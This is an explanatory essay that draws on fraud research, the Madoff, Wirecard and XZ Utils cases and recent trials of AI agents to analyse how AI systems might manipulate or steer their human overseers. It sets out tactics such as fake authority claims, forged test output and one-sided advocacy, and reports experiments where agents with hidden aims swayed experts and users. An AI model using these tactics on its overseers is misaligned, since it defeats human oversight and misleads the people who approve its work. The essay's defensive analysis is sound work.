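# Fraud victimology as a guide to how AI systems might manipulate their overseers

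## What fraud research studies and why it bears on overseers

Fraud victimology is the study of how fraudsters choose, deceive and harm their victims, and of what raises a person's risk of being defrauded. Researchers interview victims, collect fraudulent letters, analyze bank records and occasionally stage frauds themselves. Most of the people they study are members of the public who lost money, but their findings also bear on overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the people whose approval, grades or intervention limit what a system does. If a system's messages can lead an overseer to approve something they shouldn't, that limit fails even though every technical control still works.

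### Fraud and authorised fraud

Under section 2 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or to cause someone else a loss. A representation is false if it is "untrue or misleading" and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. It can also be implied, so fraud does not require an outright lie, and wearing a borrowed uniform may be enough.

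Banks divide fraud by who makes the payment. In unauthorised fraud a third party does it, for instance with stolen card details. In authorised fraud the victim is tricked into making the payment or giving permission for it. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts British losses in 2025 at £703.4 million over 3.8 million unauthorised cases and £576.4 million over 248,070 authorised ones. Authorised fraud made up 6% of the cases and 45% of the money lost. The average loss was roughly £2,300 per authorised case and £184 per unauthorised case. Controls built to keep thieves out do little against authorised fraud, because the account holder gives the instruction through the normal process.

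UK Finance, the banks' trade body, divides authorised fraud into two types. In "malicious redirection", the payer means to pay a genuine payee but the money goes elsewhere. In "malicious payee" fraud, the money reaches the person the payer intended, but for a false purpose, such as an investment that does not exist. Redirection has fallen from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to just under a quarter, and checks that the account name matches the payee may help to catch it. Malicious payee losses rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million. People who believe in the investment tend to pay despite on-screen warnings. Overseers of AI systems face both problems. An action can differ from its description, or it can match the description but rest on a false reason. Comparing the action with its description will catch only the first problem.

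### Who the overseers are

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce its risks. Some oversight happens in real time, on single outputs, and some happens over weeks, when developers retrain a system or compliance officers enforce a rule.

Four oversight jobs matter most for the comparison with fraud. People approve the actions of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps and pause for permission before actions such as running a command or spending money. Graders rate outputs, and developers train on the ratings, so a mistaken grade can affect later versions of the system. Reviewers accept or reject code and research that a system has produced. Somebody also decides whether to release a model, usually based on test results.

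Many people already direct AI agents. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Many of these people would not meet the standard of Gaube and colleagues, who expect an organisation to designate and train its overseers, but they still limit an agent when it must wait for their approval.

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) adopts four requirements for effective oversight from earlier research. Overseers need epistemic access (enough knowledge of the system and of what an intervention would do), causal power to change what happens, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. Authorised fraud mainly attacks epistemic access. The victim can still refuse to pay and wants to avoid a loss, but has false beliefs about the payment.

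### The shared position

In authorised fraud, the victim has the power to make a payment, and the fraudster needs the victim to approve it. An overseer similarly holds a power that an AI system can use only with the overseer's approval. In both cases, much of the information for the decision comes from the party that needs the approval. The decision also tends to interrupt something the person cares about more, such as finishing their work, and anyone who has approved the wrong thing has a reason to keep quiet about it. Professional training does not remove the problem, since auditors and software maintainers have also been deceived.

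The comparison has limits. A system that gets round its permissions without involving anyone is closer to a card thief, and fraud victimology has little to offer on such cases. Where the overseer has a stop button, the system needs only the overseer's inaction, which is presumably easier to obtain than agreement.

The law of fraud depends on dishonesty, and whether an AI system can be dishonest in that sense is disputable. An overseer can leave the question open, because manipulation can be measured without a theory of the system's intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative cues, from efficacy, which is how often people's beliefs or actions change as a result. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the UK, the US and India.

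### Two lists of tactics

The best-known list of con artists' methods in computer security comes from *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009), which draws seven principles from the BBC series *The Real Hustle*. In the series, Wilson and two colleagues replicated common British scams on unsuspecting people, filmed them with hidden cameras and then gave the money back. The table gives one con for each principle. The right-hand column is an extrapolation from the paper to oversight.

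| Principle | Staged con | What an overseer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction: interest in one thing hides another | Job applicants concentrate on a form and never ask whether the recruitment agency is real | A long account of good results with a change of permissions deep inside it |
| Social compliance: people obey authority | A car buyer sits in a kitchen for over 20 minutes because a false policeman told him to | A claim that the security team has ordered the change |
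| Herd: people relax when others share the risk | Accomplices pose as players around a street card game | A claim that other reviewers have approved the same step |
| Dishonesty: the victim's own wrongdoing ensures silence | Buyers of a gadget that supposedly adds free credit to travel cards cannot go to the police | A reminder that the overseer skipped a required check last week |
| Deception: people and things are not what they seem | A man in a fluorescent jacket takes a driver's keys and leaves with the car | Text that resembles a testing tool's output but that the agent wrote |
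| Need and greed: strong wants make people easy to steer | A barman pays £50 from the till for a cheap ring, expecting a £200 reward | A promise that approval will produce the result the team has long wanted |
| Time: hurried people reason less | Bidders at a very fast mock auction buy so as not to miss out | A deadline that appears just as the overseer hesitates |

This evidence is only suggestive. Stajano and Wilson acknowledge that nobody ran the cons as a controlled experiment. The editing also favoured successes. One woman, who worked with the police to help fraud victims, refused to give the fake recruiters anything useful, and the producer left her out. The list describes what can work on people, but not how often it does.

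In one of the cons, a false police officer gives a barman a pen for detecting counterfeit banknotes. It is an ordinary green marker, which writes green on any paper. When an accomplice later hands over three fake notes, the barman tests each one carefully and accepts them all, because he is using a tool that the fraudsters supplied. The programme made a similar mistake in its early episodes, when it advised viewers to verify a police officer by ringing the number on the badge. Later episodes recommended the number in the phone book. The phone book is an independent channel for checking a claim, because the person making the claim can neither supply the channel nor alter it. An overseer who relies on an agent's own summary of its tests is in the barman's position. A test record that the agent cannot edit would give the overseer an independent channel.

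The second list comes from the Office of Fair Trading's *The psychology of scams* (2009), which Lea, Fischer and Evans of the University of Exeter wrote for what was then Britain's consumer watchdog. They interviewed 30 people, 25 of whom had lost money, analysed the wording of 583 scam communications, compared victims with non-victims by questionnaire, and posted a simulated prize-draw scam to members of the public. Two tactics stood out across the different kinds of scam:

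- Appeals to trust and authority, such as an envelope marked as an official notice, with a seal.
- Visceral triggers, which work on basic needs and fears. A "miracle" cure offered to someone with arthritis is an example.

Other processes also emerged:

- Scarcity cues: a personalised letter presents the offer as unique and urgent.
- Commitment by small steps: a foreign lottery asks for one more fee, and then another, to release the winnings.
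- A huge reward beside a small cost: the prize is so large that the fee looks trivial.
- Weak control of emotion, a trait of the victim that matters more in isolated people, who have no friends at hand to calm them down.

Authority, scarcity and small steps transfer to oversight with little change. Visceral triggers transfer least well, because an overseer's stake in a request is usually professional. Stajano and Wilson found that the Exeter results matched four of their principles: social compliance, herd, need and greed, and time. That agreement between a street-con programme and a study of postal and email scams is some evidence for those principles, though both teams also knew the psychologist Robert Cialdini's earlier work on influence.

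The Office of Fair Trading report found that victims often knew more than average about the subject of the scam, such as investments, and reported putting more effort into analysing the offer than non-victims did. The Exeter team's explanation for the difference in effort is that many non-victims throw such letters away at a glance. Overseers can't do that because their job is to read the request, often as experts, so neither expertise nor diligence is enough to show that an overseer is safe. Some victims also hid their decision from family and friends, apparently half aware of what they would be told.

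### One request, four ways

Suppose an agent requests write access to a company's customer database in order to correct 200 addresses.

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, and much of it is harmless. For example, an AI can honestly persuade its overseer to approve a database change by listing the tables affected, reporting the result of a trial on a copy of the data, stating the main risk and pointing to the trial's record, all of which the overseer can weigh.

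Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing a person's reasoning, with or without false statements. For example, an AI system's request to its overseer could be entirely true but open with how long colleagues have waited and how much work a refusal would waste, and only then list the tables it wants. Fact-checking would not help the overseer here. A fixed form that puts the tables first and leaves no room for the delay or the wasted work would probably help more.

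Deception produces a false belief. Here the request cites a successful trial that never took place, and an overseer who looks for the record through an independent channel will find nothing. Deception is often a means of manipulation, and the legal definition of fraud covers it. Pressure with all the facts stated honestly would fall outside that definition but still count as manipulation.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when nobody intends to deceive. The fourth request reads exactly like the honest one, but the agent has misread the trial and reports a wrong result. The overseer approves it because the last fifty requests were fine.

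The third and fourth cases look identical on paper, since both show a false claim followed by an approval. An organisation can measure how much manipulation adds by using seeded cases, which are test items with a known right answer placed among an overseer's ordinary work. Overseers' susceptibility is how much more often they make the wrong decision when manipulated than when the same case is put neutrally. If they wrongly approve 10 of 100 bad requests in neutral wording, and 25 of 100 when the same requests come with manipulation, their susceptibility is 15 percentage points. The 10 errors made under neutral wording have other causes, including automation bias.

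Susceptibility differs from exposure, which is how often a person encounters attempts at deception. Earlier research for the Office of Fair Trading suggested that scammers had targeted nearly half of UK adults and that about one in 15 fell victim each year. Scammers approached older people more often, but the victims came from across the age range. A count of victims combines exposure with susceptibility and doesn't show how the victims differ. The literature review *Fraud typologies and victims of fraud* distinguishes victims by how much they knew of the fraud, how far they co-operated and what they lost.

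### Where overseers differ from fraud victims

Overseers know that they are dealing with an AI, which helps a little because it rules out the romance fraudster's basic lie about who is writing. But the AI can still misstate what a manager said or what a test found when it makes a request. General wariness also protects people less than they feel it does. In one Las Vegas con, a driver who had lost out to a fake valet before refused to let the con artist, Wilson, park his car. Wilson flattered him, let him park in front of the restaurant himself, and then asked for the keys, which the driver handed over.

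A second difference is that organisations can log everything a system writes to its overseers, whereas in ordinary fraud the only witness may be an embarrassed victim. Logs help only if someone examines them and the system cannot alter them. The Exeter team found that fairly crude word-counting could recognise scam letters with reasonable accuracy, so automatic screening of logs seems feasible. They also expected a creative new scam to do disproportionately well, because people learn to recognise particular kinds. A filter built on old examples would have the same weakness.

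The largest advantage overseers have over fraud victims may be that developers can test an AI system beforehand. They can run copies of the system through roughly the same interaction a thousand times and measure its propensity to manipulate before it deals with any overseer. Potential fraud victims can't test a fraudster this way. The value of these tests depends on whether the system behaves the same way in actual use.

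The last difference mostly works against the overseer's judgement, because a wrong approval usually harms the employer, a customer or a patient, and seldom the person who gave it. Overseers don't have the fear for their own savings that many scams exploit, but they also have less reason to slow down. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, which put careful overseers at a disadvantage and may not penalise bad approvals. In British payment fraud, losses have also partly shifted away from the victim. According to UK Finance, victims recovered 88% of eligible authorised losses in the first year of reimbursement rules introduced in 2024. Payment firms, which can change how payments work, bear the reimbursed losses. Stajano and Wilson argue for matching liability to what a system demands of its users, so an organisation that wants people to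 make extra checks has to make it acceptable for them to cause delays.

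## Frauds on professional checkers

Most fraud victims are spending their own money and have no duty to check anyone's claims. Examiners, auditors and software maintainers check things as part of their job, can ask for records, and work where most of the loss from a mistake falls on other people. The party they check usually knows them and can learn how they work. An overseer of an AI system is in much the same position, so a deceived professional is often a closer precedent than a deceived consumer. Three cases are unusually well documented: Bernard Madoff's deception of US regulators, the German company Wirecard's deception of its auditors, and the backdoor that someone planted in the XZ Utils software in 2024.

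### Madoff and the SEC's examiners

Madoff ran a well-known stockbroking firm in New York and also managed money for investors, whose statements showed remarkably steady profits. The investment business was a Ponzi scheme. It paid investors with other investors' money, and the trades on their statements had not taken place. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, examined the business three times and investigated it twice from 1992 onwards without finding the fraud.

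H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, then investigated the agency, and the SEC (2009) published his findings as *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) counted six substantive complaints and two press articles that should have made the agency ask whether Madoff was actually trading. One complaint, from October 2005, listed about 30 warning signs and described a Ponzi scheme as "highly likely".

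SEC examiners can demand a regulated firm's records, refer the firm for enforcement or close the file. They do not approve investments, but investors treated a closed file as approval. Madoff told hesitant investors about the SEC's earlier visits. At a U.S. Senate hearing, Kotz described a sophisticated hedge fund investor who had read the 2005 complaint and felt reassured, assuming that the SEC must have looked into it and would have caught any fraud.

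Madoff dealt with the examiners himself, sitting with junior staff for hours a day. He dropped names and told them he was on the shortlist to be the next SEC chairman. He became aggressive when they asked for documents he didn't want to hand over. He also encouraged them to look for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders). The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) records that the Washington team had already chosen to focus on front-running because it was their area of expertise, although the complaint they had received raised other issues.

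Madoff kept changing his answers. He said he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". When one examiner noticed that nobody could identify the other side of his options trades, Madoff replied that he no longer used options. In May 2005 he told a New York team that colleagues in Washington were already examining him. Neither team had known about the other. Kotz testified that the examiners were embarrassed and that it is hard to keep pressing someone who seems to know more than you do.

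The check they needed was a comparison of Madoff's claimed trades with somebody else's records. They came close to making it several times:

- In 1992, examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps track of brokers' shareholdings, but they got them from Madoff.
- In December 2003, the Washington team drafted a request for trading data to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' own regulator. Nobody sent it, on the grounds that the data would take too long to review.
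- In May 2005, Barclays, which Madoff had named as clearing trades in London, replied that his account showed no recent transactions. The official who received the reply did not pursue it, and the examiners testified that they never saw it.
- In June 2005, New York examiners wanted to visit the funds that placed money with Madoff. Their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew.
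- In the last investigation, NASD reported that Madoff had held no options on a date the staff had asked about. They took no further steps. They also drafted a letter to his supposed trading partners in Europe and decided not to send it.

In May 2006, Madoff gave investigators his DTC account number under questioning and expected them to check it. According to The Royal Gazette's *Madoff was 'astonished' to escape detection by SEC*, he later said, "I thought it was the end game, over." Nobody followed up, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

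FTI Consulting, working for the inspector general, later compared DTC's records with Madoff's paperwork. DTC's records for 26 January 2005 showed 90,200 shares of 14 large companies in Madoff's firm's account. His paperwork for a single client fund showed 35,682,300, almost 400 times as many.

At the Senate hearing, Kotz agreed that one phone call or letter would have exposed the fraud. The SEC Office of Inspector General later said, more cautiously, that the comparison would have raised a serious warning sign and that further inquiry would then probably have uncovered the scheme. That version seems safer because on some days Madoff claimed to hold a fund's whole portfolio in US Treasury bills. Foreign institutions could also hold these, so a single question about one of those days might have had an unclear answer.

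Kotz looked for bribery and for interference from senior officials, and found neither. Many of the junior examiners had worked hard. He attributed the failure to too much trust in a famous man, a scope set too narrowly, inexperienced staff with little support, and pressure to finish and start the next examination. He doubted that more staff doing the same things would have helped. No examiner had discovered the fraud by the time Madoff confessed in December 2008.

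As a remedy, the SEC agreed to verify a sample of trades or balances with third parties whenever an examination involves specific allegations of fraud. Overseers of AI systems will rarely receive a detailed complaint about the request in front of them, so they would need to verify samples routinely.

### Wirecard and its auditors

Wirecard processed card payments. It said that partner companies did the work where it had no licence, and that a large share of the resulting cash sat in escrow accounts in Asia controlled by a trustee. Wirecard's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), decided each year whether to sign off the accounts, and investors took its signature as confirmation that the cash existed.

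Fortune (2020), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that from 2016 to 2018 EY's auditors relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee to confirm funds at OCBC Bank in Singapore. OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. In 2019 Wirecard said it had moved the balances to the Philippines, and EY saw statements for those accounts too.

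Wirecard had put the trustee forward as a witness, so the trustee was not an independent source. It looked like one, which is probably why the arrangement worked. Wirecard did not control what OCBC would say, so the available check was to ask the bank directly, using contact details that came from neither Wirecard nor the trustee.

The *Financial Times* had less power than an auditor but went further outside the company. It contacted 34 supposed customers of one partner and found inconsistencies in the story. After its articles, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) lists the obstacles. Some documents arrived months late or not at all, and Wirecard repeatedly postponed interviews with important staff. Almost everything KPMG received was an electronic copy that it could not authenticate,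 and it received no bank statements or confirmations for the escrow accounts for 2016 to 2018. KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the partner revenues existed.

KPMG received more than 200 million records for December 2019 from a platform that Wirecard had set up, and its interim analysis found no material difference between these records and Wirecard's accounts. But both sets of figures came from Wirecard, so their agreement could not show that there was money in a bank. An overseer who checks an agent's detailed log against the agent's summary has the same problem if the agent wrote both.

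KPMG handled the bank confirmations better. It had letters from two banks, dated March 2020 and addressed to EY, that named Wirecard companies as the beneficiaries of the funds. KPMG declined to vouch for the letters until it heard directly from the responsible departments at each bank, but the pandemic had delayed those replies.

Its caution was justified. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging papers KPMG had asked for about a €50 million payment in 2018, supposedly from one of the escrow accounts. He denied any part in the wider fraud. KPMG received forgeries when it asked the company for more evidence, because its requests showed the forger what the investigators needed to see.

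KPMG's refusal to reach a conclusion was also open to misuse. Within a week, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) said that the revenues "have been verified" by the standard of an annual audit. Wirecard's chief executive said there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts over account balances", according to the NZ Herald. An overseer who cannot reach a conclusion should therefore record the decision as a refusal to approve, because someone may later cite an open question as evidence of approval.

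On 18 June 2020, Wirecard disclosed that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion of the cash, which BTW Media calls the trigger for the collapse. Wirecard admitted that the money did not exist and became insolvent the same month. The auditors' power to withhold approval worked, but only after they had spent years accepting substitutes for confirmation from the bank.

### XZ Utils and its maintainer

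XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and many Linux systems depend on it. Lasse Collin, who led the design of its file format, maintained it as an unpaid hobby. A maintainer decides which changes to accept, who else may make changes directly, and who may publish new versions. Collin gradually gave all three powers to a contributor using the name Jia Tan, who then published versions containing a backdoor. The backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on affected machines without logging in.

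Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the events from public mailing lists and code records.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch (a proposed change to the code) |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin merges the first patch under Jia Tan's email address |
| 22 April 2022 | "Jigar Kumar" complains that a patch from Jia Tan is still waiting |
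| 19 May 2022 | "Dennis Ens" asks whether anyone maintains the Java version; Collin apologises and says that Jia Tan may get a bigger role |
| 7–22 June 2022 | Kumar and Ens press in four emails for a new maintainer or more power for Jia Tan |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin calls Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes directly, so Collin must have granted access by then |
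| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a version for the first time |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Jia Tan hides the backdoor among test files and publishes version 5.6.0 |
| 25–28 March 2024 | "Hans Jansen" and other unknown accounts urge the Linux distribution Debian to adopt version 5.6.1; Jia Tan asks Ubuntu to do the same |
| 28–29 March 2024 | The developer Andres Freund reports the backdoor privately, then warns the public |

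Jia Tan earned trust by doing useful work for as long as many romance frauds last. The other accounts made Collin's caution look like neglect. When Kumar first complained, Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. On 8 June Collin explained that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do, and reminded everyone that the project was unpaid. Ens expressed sympathy, told him to be aware of his own limits, and asked why he didn't hand over part of the project.

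Much of this was true. Collin had already written that his resources were too limited and that something had to change. But the senders' identities were probably fake. Many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks someone probably created them to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. This was an example of the herd principle from Stajano and Wilson's list.

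Looking up the complainants was possible, but that is a lot to expect of a volunteer answering email. A more practical check became possible later, when the 5.6.0 package was published with a build script that activated the backdoor and was missing from the public source code. Anyone could have compared the two, although a difference would not have been alarming by itself because packages normally contain some extra files. Building directly from the public source makes this comparison unnecessary, and Arch Linux switched to doing so on the day Freund reported the backdoor. The malicious code itself was in binary test files, which are common in compression projects and which reviewers can't read like ordinary code.

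Jia Tan also moved into positions that would receive warnings of problems. From November 2022, bug reports went to both maintainers. In March 2023 Jia Tan became the recipient of bugs found by Google's automated testing service, and in July made those tests run without a feature that the backdoor would later use. Cox notes that the July change may have been innocent, but together the changes gave Jia Tan partial control over several of the project's outside checks.

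After the handover, Jia Tan could publish a release without anyone else's approval. Duo quotes Feross Aboukhadijeh, the head of a software security company, as saying that the attacker was "the person who was legitimately authorized to publish this". Freund reported the backdoor 33 days after the first infected version was released. By then, Red Hat's Linux distributions had shown memory errors at the backdoor's entry point. Jia Tan had responded with a misleading fix on 8 March and hidden the real one in the test files the next day. A maintainer can choose how to explain a fault, but has much less control over what the software does on other people's computers.

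### Choosing the nearest precedent

An overseer can use these three famous failures to identify a check that people in a similar position skipped, but not to estimate how often checkers are deceived or how often the skipped checks would succeed. The overseer can find the closest precedent by answering three questions.

1. Who holds the evidence? If an outside body holds records that the AI system cannot write to, the job resembles the Madoff examinations, and the main danger is that nobody asks for them. If the evidence comes from the system or from a source that it chose, the job is closer to the Wirecard audit, and further requests to the system will add little. If the evidence is open to everyone but too long or obscure to read, XZ Utils is the better match.
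2. How long does the relationship last? A single request from an unfamiliar system is still closest to consumer fraud. A review with a beginning and an end resembles an examination or an audit. Months of good work followed by wider permissions resemble XZ Utils. This can apply even to an agent that remembers nothing between sessions, because the overseer remembers, and the permissions remain.
3. Does the checker depend on the checked party? The SEC's examiners needed Madoff's explanations but not his money or labour. KPMG's client was the company it was investigating, and it could not finish without the co-operation of Wirecard and its partners. Collin needed someone to share the work. The more a refusal would cost the overseer, the less the decision should rest on that overseer alone.

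If the answers point to different cases, the answer about evidence should take priority because it determines which checks are possible. The other two help predict why someone might skip those checks. The table applies the questions to some common oversight jobs. The matches are judgements, and the details of a particular job could change them.

| Oversight job | Evidence | Relationship and dependence | Nearest precedent | First check |
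|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an agent's one-off purchase | Seller's and bank's records | Minutes; little dependence | Consumer authorised fraud | Look up the payee separately |
| Approving an agent's changes to company systems | Logs that the agent cannot edit | Weeks; some dependence | Madoff | Compare a sample of its claims with the logs |
| Grading research answers | Mostly the answer and its own citations | Short but repeated; little dependence | Wirecard | Open a sample of the sources without using the answer's links or quotations |
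| Deciding on a model's release | Test summaries that an AI system helped to write | Weeks; the employer wants a release | Wirecard | Get the raw results from the machine that ran the tests |
| Reviewing a coding agent's work | Open code, too much to read | Months or years; the team needs the output | XZ Utils | Build from reviewed source |

Suppose a coding agent has worked on a company's payment software for eight months, and the team is deciding whether to let it publish new versions. The whole team can see the code, but it includes large generated files that nobody reads, and the team would miss its deadlines without the agent. The case resembles XZ Utils in all three respects. The team should therefore build each version from source that a person has reviewed, and reject any file that nobody can read or regenerate. Bug reports and test alerts should reach a person without passing through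 the agent. If other agents support letting it publish, the team needs to find out who runs them before counting their opinions as independent. The eight good months are evidence about the changes that people reviewed, but much weaker evidence of what the agent would do if it could publish unreviewed ones.

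## How far AI systems already sway the people who check their work

People carried out the Madoff, Wirecard and XZ Utils deceptions, so those cases cannot show how much influence an AI system has over its overseers. Researchers have begun to measure this influence directly. The most informative experiment so far is a randomised trial that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in October 2026. It tested whether professional analysts follow an AI agent's preferences on questions with two reasonable answers.

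### Anthropic's coin-flip trial

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 analysts a dataset and a coding agent, Claude Code, and asked them for a policy recommendation. They had recruited 61 people, but the other 11 chose to work without AI, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026). All 50 had passed a test of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to distinguish causes from coincidences. About 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. However, just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, and the group was new to farming as a subject, according to KIberblick's German account of the paper, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

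The analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative whose board had to decide whether to roll out or discontinue a subsidised advisory service. About 40% of members had enrolled. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but had not said how to measure productivity. An analyst therefore had to make four choices to reach an estimate, and a fifth about what to recommend. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists these choices.

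| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | By how much each group changed over time (difference-in-differences) | By their levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll the service out | Discontinue it |

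A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option, but also to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The participants did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed. The team publicly registered its analysis plan after 17 participants had already started.

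On the four analytical choices, participants went with the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be 50% whatever the analysts preferred, because a coin flip decided which option the agent recommended. For example, if every analyst preferred yield per hectare and ignored the agent, about half would still match it, since the agent would have recommended yield per hectare to about half of them.

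The paper also gives the result as an effect of 72 percentage points. Averaged over the four choices, participants picked an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when it favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option merely to defy the agent, these figures are consistent with the agent deciding 72% of the choices and having no effect on the other 28%, half of which matched its preference by chance.

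Many participants probably had no prior opinion. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in over three-quarters of the decisions. In 39% of them, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But participants who did have a view first switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against it, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. These switching figures rest on a minority of the decisions, so they are less precise than the 86%, but a lack of prior opinion cannot explain them.

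### Why the recommendation moved less

The agent's preference about the recommendation itself had a much smaller effect, about 17 points. With 50 participants, the team could not rule out a true effect of zero (p = 0.069).

One likely reason is that the analyst already had an estimate by then, and the board had set a threshold for it. Someone who has just calculated a gain of 1% can't easily recommend a roll-out, whatever the agent prefers. It's also unclear whether the agent could get people to ignore their own estimates. Its preference raised by 23 percentage points the share who recommended a policthat conflicted with their estimate, but that result wasn't statistically significant either.

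The estimate already reflected four earlier choices that could have gone either way. 新智元 reports that each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, which is a lot when the threshold is 3% to 4%. Suppose the gain is 6% measured by yield per hectare but 2% measured by yield per unit of cost. An agent that wins the argument about which measure to use has then largely settled the recommendation before anyone discusses it.

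The 17-point figure leaves this route out. A separate coin flip decided which recommendation the agent favoured, so an agent that favoured a roll-out was as likely as not to have argued earlier for choices that lowered the estimate, and over many participants those earlier effects cancel out. To capture them, Herdagdelen and colleagues tried to predict each participant's recommendation from the agent's assigned preferences on the analytical choices. They got 82% of the roll-out-or-discontinue recommendations right, against 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the registered results. If the result holds up, an overseer who waits until the final decision to pay close attention will do so after the agent has already influenced the analysis behind it.

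### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so forgetfulness doesn't explain this. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

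Professionals behaved this way before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the listed price influenced them, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

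An organisation therefore can't find out how much an AI system influences its overseers by asking them. A written justification is also weaker evidence of independent thought than it looks, since the reasons in it may have come from the system under review. The Anthropic team detected the influence only because it knew what the coin had assigned and could check whether people's choices changed with the assignment.

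### Steering without fraud

The agent used none of the con artists' tactics that Stajano and Wilson list. According to KIberblick, it did not deceive anyone, and the paper attributes its influence to "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. An overseer who searched its messages for false statements would presumably have found little, and checking the data through an independent channel would have confirmed that they were genuine.

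Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, considers this a classic case of subconscious manipulation. It is also reasonable to call it ordinary persuasion, because the agent gave arguments that participants could weigh. The trial can't settle the matter because, according to its own paper, participants may have been persuaded or may simply have gone along. The trial also doesn't measure susceptibility, because neither option in these pairs was wrong.

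Madoff encouraged examiners to look for front-running, a legitimate concern that drew their attention away from his Ponzi scheme. An agent that helps to evaluate an AI model could likewise influence which tests count, how to score borderline answers and which failures to dismiss as noise. Each choice might be defensible, but together they could determine whether the model passes.

Because the trial assigned the agent's preferences, it shows that an agent can sway reviewers, not how likely agents are to do so unprompted. But agents also have preferences without instructions. When the team ran the agent with no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Two reviewers who use the same agent may therefore agree because it leaned the same way both times. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that this could create a false consensus and make AI safety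 reviews less independent (*AI悄悄“带偏”专家*, 2026).

Expertise offered no clear protection. IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, though a trial of 50 people could detect only large differences. Expertise seemed more helpful in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, an October 2026 study of 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and scrutinise the agent's work. The two findings are compatible because people who scrutinise work for errors will find none in a one-sided case for a defensible option.

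An overseer who refused all AI help might avoid its hidden bias but make more ordinary mistakes. Serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of the analyses that people did alone and 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes alone and 65 with the agent. The size of these gaps is uncertain because only 11 people worked alone, and they had chosen to do so.

An easier measure is for users to write down their preference before asking the agent for its opinion. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first, or make the best case for each option. Turner recommends standing instructions for an agent to list its judgement calls and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. These proposals follow sensibly from the results, but the trial did not compare them.

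People can also end up with a plainly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The 233 participants rated their options in everyday decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each decision had four options, one of them designed to be best. Some advisers were neutral, some had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and some had both that aim and a set of established influence tactics. The hidden aims shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful. The participants were members of the public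 with no duty to check anything, so the effects may differ in size for overseers. But the result is a good reason not to treat satisfaction scores as evidence that a system is honest with the people who approve its work.

### Two studies of training on human approval

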